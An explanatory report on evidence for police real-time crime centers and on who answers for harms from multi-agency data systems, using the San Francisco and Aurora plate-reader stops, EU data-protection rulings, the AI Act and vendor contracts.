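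A crime is cleared when police make an arrest or close the case for certain other reasons. The Chicago increases are relative, so if police cleared 10 percent of property crimes before, a 12 percent increase would raise that to 11.2 percent. In Miami, if police cleared 40 percent of violent crimes without the center, 66 percent higher odds would mean about 53 percent with it. That is a large effect, but matching can adjust only for differences that appear in the data, so the estimate is too high if analysts joined the cases that already had a promising lead.

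Chicago opened its first centers in early 2017 in two of its most violent districts, just after a year of exceptional violence. Crime would probably have fallen there anyway, since an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. The centers also came with gunshot detectors, extra cameras and new routines for planning patrols. The studies measure the combined effect of all these changes, so a city can't use them to estimate what it would gain by connecting its existing cameras to one platform.

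The New York paper on the Domain Awareness System reports that the city's crime index fell by 6 percent after police deployed the system across the department in 2013. The paper does not compare New York with another city, and crime in New York had already been falling for two decades. It also estimates that the system saves $50 million a year in staff time. That is easier to believe, because officers can now find on a phone what they once had to request from headquarters, but the estimate comes from the system's builders.

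The best-designed study is a randomised trial in Newark, New Jersey, reported in *The Effects of Merging Proactive CCTV Monitoring with Directed Police Patrol* (Piza, Caplan and colleagues, 2015). The researchers randomly divided 38 camera areas into two equal groups. In one group, an extra operator watched the cameras and could send two patrol cars reserved for this work. Violent crime and disorder fell there relative to the other group, while drug activity changed little. Both groups already had cameras, so the improvement came from the extra operator and the dedicated patrol cars. A short-staffed department that buys cameras as a substitute for officers may not get the same result.

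Together, these studies make it likely that the centers help police solve some crimes. The evidence that they prevent violence is much weaker. The Seattle auditors also called the evidence "thin", which describes how much has been proved rather than how well the centers work. Bob Kettle, who chairs the city council's public safety committee, disagrees with the auditors. He argues that solving crimes prevents later ones, because a few people commit many of the offences. If one person would have committed ten crimes and police catch him after the second, they prevent eight. This is plausible for burglary and car theft, but it assumes that an arrest leads to a conviction or some other change that stops him.

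### The evaluation still to come in Seattle

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania are evaluating Seattle's cameras and center with the city's inspector general, and should report in early 2027. The police have said success would include less violent crime and faster responses to the most urgent calls, without excessive police presence, and that residents should feel safer and trust the police more. Naming these measures in advance helps, because otherwise the police could judge success by whichever one improved.

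Barry Friedman, founder of the Policing Project, thinks such research is very difficult because it is hard to find a control group or to know whether police could have solved a case another way. Seattle put its cameras where violence was concentrated, so comparing those streets with the rest of the city would be misleading. The mayor's pause may have provided a better comparison. The council chose Capitol Hill and part of the Central District for cameras in September 2025, but neither had them when Wilson made her announcement 14 months later. Officials thought both areas needed cameras, which makes these areas more like the streets that already had them.

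That comparison will end once the new cameras are on. Council member Eddie Lin wanted Mayor Wilson to wait for the evaluation before adding cameras, partly to get better protections and oversight. Asked about the lack of a controlled experiment, Wilson said that conversations with officers and the center's staff had convinced her the cameras help. The city could still learn more about their effect by installing the new cameras in stages and in random order.

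## Who answers for a decision made from many agencies' data

Suppose a city stops a tenant's housing benefit because a score built from five agencies' records wrongly suggests fraud. The benefits office relied on the score, and the analytics office that computed it relied on the records. The agencies supplied the records but decided nothing about the tenant. Each office and agency can truthfully say that another was partly responsible.

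### What "responsible" can mean

People use the word for at least four things:

- Causal responsibility: someone's act or omission contributed to the outcome.
- Moral responsibility: they deserve blame. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, follow the philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom blame requires both causing the harm and some fault, such as carelessness.
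- Legal responsibility: the law makes them pay compensation or face a penalty.
- Accountability: in Bovens's sense, they must explain themselves to a forum that can judge them.

A person can have one of these without the others. A clerk who correctly records a stolen car helps cause every stop that follows, but has done nothing wrong. A city may have to pay for an officer's mistake that its leaders could not have prevented. A council can question a police chief about a stop she first heard about the next morning. Cooper and colleagues point out that a forum may choose to question people because of their rank, money or ability to explain, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

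### The parties in a chain

The table shows who might contribute to the decision about the tenant.

| Party | What it does | What it often can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying agency | Records an unpaid debt | What others will infer from the debt |
| Integrator | Links the debt to the tenant | Whether the agency recorded the debt correctly |
| Software vendor | Provides the platform | How staff use the results |
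| Model builder | Chooses the inputs, weights and threshold | False matches in the records |
| Deciding agency | Sets the rules for acting on scores | How the software reached a score |
| Front-line officer | Stops the benefit | Almost everything except the score |

One organisation can fill several of these roles. Outside suppliers make the chain harder to see, and *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) warns that public agencies' heavy reliance on them limits independent auditing. *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party can't see the rest of the chain. For example, a benefits office may know its vendor but not the company that supplies the vendor's name-matching software. Outsiders often can't see the chain either, and *Mapping the AI Supply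 Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organisations depend on which.

### The argument that nobody is to blame

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. Helen Nissenbaum extended the idea to computers in 1996. No one person in a software company makes all the decisions, and different teams write different parts of a program. The finished program also depends on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware or its interaction with the code.

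Applied to combined city data, the argument runs like this:

1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they knew, or should have known, about the danger and could have prevented it.
2. In a combined system, the fault often lies in how the parts interact, which no party knows about or controls.
3. In those cases, no party deserves blame.

Some people conclude that if nobody deserves blame for the harm, nobody has to answer for it, but this assumes that only those who deserve blame have to answer.

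The second premise describes a real problem. Suppose a state's number plates have three letters and three digits, which allows 17,576,000 combinations. Its cameras compare only those characters with a national list of stolen vehicles, and the list includes 2,000 plates in the same format from other states. If the cameras read 50,000 plates a day and every combination is equally likely, about six innocent drivers a day will trigger an alert. This happens even though the cameras read every plate correctly and the list is accurate, because the software doesn't compare the states.

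*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies may withhold information about risks for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only once a customer starts using the system. It proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. This is sensible, but it requires someone to establish all four for every party.

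### Someone connected the parts

Whoever decided to connect the cameras to the national list may not have known about the false alerts, but that is a poor excuse if they could have found out with reasonable effort. A few minutes of arithmetic or a trial with plates from a neighbouring state would have revealed the problem. In many cases, the second premise is true only because nobody checked, and under the first premise, people can be blamed for what they should have known.

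It is harder to blame anyone when a connection between databases grew out of several small decisions. One official agrees to share a list, another buys cameras, and a third switches on alerts years later, after the other two have retired. Thompson suggested in 2014 that governments assign people in advance to look for defects in how an organisation is set up. A city could do this by naming an official for each connection, who must test it before anyone acts on the results. If the city never assigns this job, the people who could have assigned it bear some responsibility for what goes wrong.

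The standard for what people should have known also changes over time. Programmers have long treated bugs as inevitable, but Cooper and colleagues observe that better tools can make an error that once seemed unavoidable look sloppy. They also consider it technically possible to trace a harm through a chain of software, though a city can do this only if it has kept the necessary records.

Some interactions would still escape any reasonable test. If one of them hurts somebody, perhaps nobody deserves blame, and blaming someone anyway would be unfair. Such cases should be less common than the argument suggests, and the same fault should rarely cause more than one.

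### A misread plate in San Francisco

On the night of 30 March 2009, a plate reader on a San Francisco police car misread the plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, which belonged to a wanted grey GMC truck. The police department taught its officers to read the plate by eye and confirm that the number was wanted before acting on an alert, according to the appeals court's opinion in her case, *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014).

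The officers in the camera car already had a suspect in custody, so they radioed the alert to others. Their photograph of the plate was too blurry to read. Officer Alberto Esparza asked a dispatcher to check plate 5SOW750, and the dispatcher confirmed it was wanted. Esparza did not say whether he had read the plate himself.

Sergeant Ja Han Kim saw the Lexus pass and noticed that the first three characters matched. He followed it and stopped behind it at a red light, where he had a clear view of the plate but did not read the rest. He also knew that the wanted number belonged to a grey truck. When other officers arrived, Kim had Green pull over. At least four officers pointed guns at her, and Kim handcuffed her while she knelt. She was 47, alone and cooperative, and she had no criminal record. She said the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes. The officers discovered the mistake when Kim checked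 her whole plate. He later admitted that if he had read it beforehand, he would have had no grounds to stop her.

The department required both checks but had no policy on who should make them. A trial judge thought it reasonable for Kim to assume that Esparza had read the plate, and ruled for the city. The appeals court reversed that decision in May 2014. Officers may rely on what colleagues tell them, but Esparza had told Kim nothing about a visual check, and a jury could find that Kim should not have assumed there had been one. The city argued that the mismatch between truck and Lexus suggested that a thief had swapped the plates. Thieves do swap plates, but the court thought the mismatch was arguably a reason to look again, because the readers often made mistakes.

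Kim made a small-scale version of the many-hands argument. He said he could not be liable for excessive force because he was not among the officers pointing guns at Green after she was handcuffed. Sessions replied that Kim wasn't pointing a gun only because he was restraining her, so a jury could find him an integral participant.

The court sent the claims against Kim to a jury and revived the claim against the city, but did not find anyone liable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *San Francisco bans city use of facial recognition technology tools* (2019), the city spent $500,000 to settle lawsuits over the stop. The newspaper traces the city's 2019 surveillance ordinance to the case. The ordinance required police to confirm plate-reader results with the state's justice department before detaining anyone.

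The San Francisco Police Department's *Surveillance Technology Policy* (2023) for plate readers now requires "the officer conducting the stop" to read the plate by eye and confirm that the vehicle is still listed as stolen or wanted. The city's elected Board of Supervisors amended and approved the policy through *Ordinance No. 255-23*.

### A matching number in Aurora

On 2 August 2020, a plate reader in Aurora, a Denver suburb, flagged Brittney Gilliam's blue Dodge SUV. The car had Colorado plates, but a stolen motorcycle from Montana had the same plate number. Sentinel Colorado's *No charges for Aurora cops who drew guns on handcuffed Black girls* reports the police chief's explanation that the readers searched only by number, not by state or make. The officers did not check a national database, which would have shown that the alert was for a different vehicle.

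Gilliam was with her six-year-old daughter, her 12-year-old sister and two nieces aged 14 and 17. Officers ordered them out at gunpoint, made the girls lie face down in a car park, and handcuffed Gilliam and some of the girls. *Family of Black girls handcuffed, held at gunpoint by Colorado police* (Slevin, 2024) reports that the officers kept their guns drawn for about three and a half minutes and took off the girls' handcuffs after about eight and a half. One of the two officers who began the stop had graduated from the police academy two days earlier.

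An out-of-date record could have led to the same kind of stop. CBS News' *Aurora Police Officers Won't Face Charges For Drawing Guns On Black Children* reports that someone had stolen the Dodge months earlier and that Aurora police had returned it the next day.

In January 2021 prosecutors called the stop "unacceptable and preventable" but did not charge the officers, partly because they had followed their training. In WGCU News' *No Charges For Colorado Officers Who Held Black Children At Gunpoint* (2021), the chief says that officers are trained to draw their weapons and order everyone in the car to lie on the ground, but must have discretion to depart from that training. A consultant for the prosecutors also found that the officers had acted as trained, and strongly recommended changing the training. If that excuses the officers, responsibility may lie with the people who wrote the training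 and chose a plate reader that ignored the state.

The department suspended one of the officers for 160 hours. In February 2024 a city spokesman confirmed a $1.9 million settlement with the family (Sutton, *Colorado city will pay $1.9 million settlement after officers drew weapons*).

| | San Francisco, 2009 | Aurora, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| List of wanted vehicles | Correctly described a grey truck | Correctly described a Montana motorcycle |
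| Plate reader | Read a 3 as a 7 | Read the plate correctly but ignored the state |
| Officers at the stop | Did not read the whole plate | Did not check the national database |
| Police department | Had not decided who should check | Taught a gunpoint stop, with no specific training on children |
| City | Paid about $500,000 | Paid $1.9 million |

Reading the plate by eye would have prevented the San Francisco stop but not the Aurora one, because Gilliam's plate did show the number in the alert. To prevent the Aurora stop, an officer would also have had to compare the plate's state or the type of vehicle with the stolen vehicle's. At least one Colorado police directive now requires officers to check the state. According to the Aurora Police Department's *Camera Technology*, the department's cameras now also record a vehicle's make and colour. That would help only if the software or an officer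 compares those details with the stolen vehicle's before anyone draws a gun.

The Aurora check would have cost very little. If an officer's time costs $100 an hour and the check takes a minute, $1.9 million would pay for more than a million checks.

### What an officer can fairly be expected to check

The argument fails for the front-line officers in these cases, because they could have checked the result without understanding the software. Kim didn't know that the plate reader had made a mistake, but he knew that it sometimes did, and he could have read the plate's seven characters himself at a red light. The Aurora officers could have looked up the vehicle.

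The law in California has become clearer since then. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages in federal civil rights cases unless they violated a clearly established right. In *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024), the Ninth Circuit cited Green's case and an earlier one as having clearly established that officers can be liable for a gunpoint stop based only on reasonable suspicion. It denied the officers immunity on the facts as the plaintiffs presented them. Officers in California can therefore no longer plausibly claim that the law on such stops is unclear, but the ruling does not bind courts in Colorado.

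A duty to verify can also be unfair. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs a crash. An officer in the benefits office who sees only "fraud risk: 74" can't check the score. If the office requires her to confirm every score, her signature protects the model builder without helping the tenant. To make the duty fair, the office has to give her the records behind the score, enough time to read them and the authority to disagree. If she handles 60 cases in a six-hour day, she has six minutes for each, which may be enough to notice that a debt belongs to someone with a different birth date but not to ring the agency that recorded it.

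### Liability without blame

The law can make an organisation pay even if no individual deserves blame. California generally holds a city liable for its employees' wrongful acts at work, even if the city itself did nothing wrong. Federal civil rights law is stricter for plaintiffs, who must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation. Green's case involved both kinds of claim, and the lack of a rule on who should check the plate was relevant to the federal one.

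Cities usually pay for their officers as well. Joanna Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, found that governments paid 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in civil rights cases against police. Gilliam's lawyer planned to sue under a 2020 Colorado law that makes officers contribute if their employer decides they did not act in good faith and with a reasonable belief that their actions were lawful. The officer's share is 5 percent or $25,000, whichever is less, so an officer would pay at most 1.3 percent of $1.9 million.

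Liability without blame compensates the victim without making her find out which of six parties made the mistake. It also gives the city a reason to fix the system, since the city will pay again if it doesn't. But the money comes from taxpayers, and a settlement can end a case before anyone has explained in court what went wrong. The payment also helps only the person who sued. Every Colorado driver who shared a plate number with a stolen vehicle in another state faced the same danger as Gilliam, but they learn nothing from a payment to her. Cooper and colleagues therefore think it can be unclear whether an organisation is accountable to the person it harmed or to everyone it put at risk.

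An EU directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 extends strict liability to software makers. A person harmed by defective software, for example through injury or destroyed property, can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. A wrongly stopped benefit would not normally count as such harm, so the tenant would have to rely on data protection law.

### When the score is the decision

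The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply for explicit consent, contracts that need such a decision, and laws that authorise it with suitable safeguards. An organisation could once try to avoid the rule by splitting the work, so that one body computed the score and an employee of another made the decision.

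The EU Court of Justice largely closed that gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked, but called the details a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low.

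The court reasoned that if the bank alone had made a decision, the woman would have had to ask the bank for an explanation, and the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA knew but would have had no duty to tell her, so the ruling gives it that duty.

By the same logic, a city's analytics office makes a decision when it scores tenants for the benefits office and the benefits staff nearly always follow the score. It can't claim that it only gives advice. It would need a law that authorises such scoring and protects the tenants, or one of the other exceptions. The judgment concerned contracts, so this reading extends it to public benefits, but the regulation's wording covers both.

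The court did not say how often the recipient must follow a score for the score to count as the decision. It probably does if staff stop the benefit in 97 of 100 flagged cases, but probably doesn't if they read each file and stop it in 40. The analytics office can't know which applies unless the benefits office tells it, so the two need to keep and share figures on how often staff follow the score. The EU's police directive has its own rule on automated decisions, so the ruling applies to a score for police only by analogy.

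### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the court ruled on what such an explanation has to include. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that had actually produced her result. Sending her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

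If the company believes that part of the answer is a trade secret or concerns other people, it has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person who asked may see. This procedure lets an outsider check the calculation without publishing the model, and it would have met much of the Dutch court's objection to SyRI's secret risk model.

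For the tenant, a good explanation might be: "Your score was 74 and our threshold is 70. Without the unpaid debt of €1,200 from 2023, it would have been 58." If she never had such a debt, she knows at once that someone else's record was matched to her. The explanation can expose a fault between two agencies that neither had noticed, because only she knows both her own history and what the city has recorded about it.

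An explanation works less well when the mistake is spread across many inputs or when records are missing. A tenant can't easily recognise that the model would have scored her lower if it had found her disability file. A false debt may also be one of several equally important reasons for her score, and an explanation that mentions only another reason would be accurate but useless to her.

### Agencies that share control

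In EU law, a controller is an organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor, such as a company that hosts a database, handles the data on a controller's instructions. If two agencies jointly decide why and how to process the data, they are joint controllers. They must agree openly on who does what, such as answering requests or correcting errors, and make the essence of the agreement available to the people the data describes.

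Those people aren't bound by the agreement. The tenant can exercise her rights against either agency, even if the agreement assigns her request to the other one. If the agencies break the rules and both are responsible for the harm, she can claim the full amount from one of them without waiting for them to settle their shares. Suppose a court awards her €10,000 and she collects it all from the benefits office. If the analytics office was 60 percent responsible, the benefits office can recover €6,000 from it.

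An agency escapes liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the event that caused the damage. An agency that can't show what it did with the data may therefore have to pay, whereas in an ordinary negligence claim, confusion about who made a mistake tends to protect all the parties.

The Court of Justice has held that joint controllers do not necessarily share responsibility equally, and that each is a controller only for the operations whose purposes and means it helps to decide. An agency that is legally required to supply its debt register and has no say in the scoring may be a separate controller. It must still keep its records accurate. If it corrects a debt, it must tell everyone who received the data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

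### Providers and deployers

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

| | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer of a high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | Manage risks, check training data, document and test the system | If a public body, assess the likely effects on people's rights |
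| Data | Use suitable data to train and test the system | Make sure that input data it controls are relevant and representative |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Assign competent people with authority to do so |
| Records | Build in automatic logging | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Afterwards | Monitor performance and correct faults | Report serious incidents and explain the system's role in certain decisions |

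High-risk uses include assessing whether people qualify for public benefits, sorting emergency calls, and some kinds of police profiling. If the analytics office builds the tenant model and puts it into service under its own name, it is the provider, and the benefits office is the deployer. A city that buys a general analysis tool and turns it into a fraud detector can also become the provider, because anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

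The Act's division of duties between providers and deployers leaves gaps. The agency that supplied the false debt is neither, so only data protection law covers its mistake. A simple set of rules written entirely by people, like New York's filter for illegal conversions, may not count as AI. Software that reads a number plate and looks it up in a list probably isn't high-risk by itself, so a stop like Green's or Gilliam's could happen in Europe without anyone breaking the Act's high-risk rules.

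Those rules also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as benefits and policing, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts or medical devices, they now start on 2 August 2028. Until the rules apply, the tenant has to rely mainly on data protection law and the SCHUFA ruling.

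### What a software contract settles

American cities have no equivalent federal law, so their contracts with vendors matter more. Peregrine Technologies, which Nick Noone and Ben Rudolph founded in 2018 (Firstenberg, 2026, *A company linked to Palantir sells controversial data analysis software*), sells police departments in the San Francisco Bay Area software for analysing their data. In 2026 it raised $250 million at a valuation of $6.8 billion. Such a company could afford to compensate someone harmed by a wrong link, but its contract with the city partly determines whether it would have to.

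The table shows which points contracts for hosted software commonly settle and which they leave open. A department may negotiate better terms with Peregrine or any other vendor.

| | What the contract usually settles | What it often leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The department owns the data it loads | Who controls the links and profiles that the software derives from them |
| Access | Authorised staff may log in, and the vendor may enter to maintain the system | Whether another agency must delete what it has copied when sharing ends |
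| Error | The vendor does not guarantee that the customer's data are accurate, and limits what it will pay | Who must look for false matches, correct the copies and tell the people affected |

Contracts often limit what the vendor must pay to about a year's fees. Suppose a department pays $200,000 a year, and a false link leads to a police stop and a $1.9 million settlement. Even if the vendor was entirely at fault, the city would bear at least $1.7 million. The limit doesn't bind the person who was stopped, because she never signed the contract. She could sue the vendor, but she would need to show that it owed her a duty of care and that its software caused the stop. The vendor would probably reply that an officer should have checked the link.

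A city can fill some of the gaps with its own rules. San Francisco's plate-reader policy lets outside vendors host the data, generally limits storage to 12 months and forbids selling it. If officers break the rules, the police chief can suspend them for up to ten days, and the city's police commission can impose heavier penalties. The policy is weaker on other agencies that receive the data. The police department promises only that it "will endeavor to ensure" that they follow the same rules.

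The points about error are the easiest to settle before signing the contract. A department could require the vendor to show which records support each link, report known faults to all its customers, and send every correction to the agencies that received the uncorrected version. It could also name the employee who has to act when a resident reports a mistake. Adding these terms later is much harder, because by then the department's officers depend on the platform and the vendor has less reason to agree.
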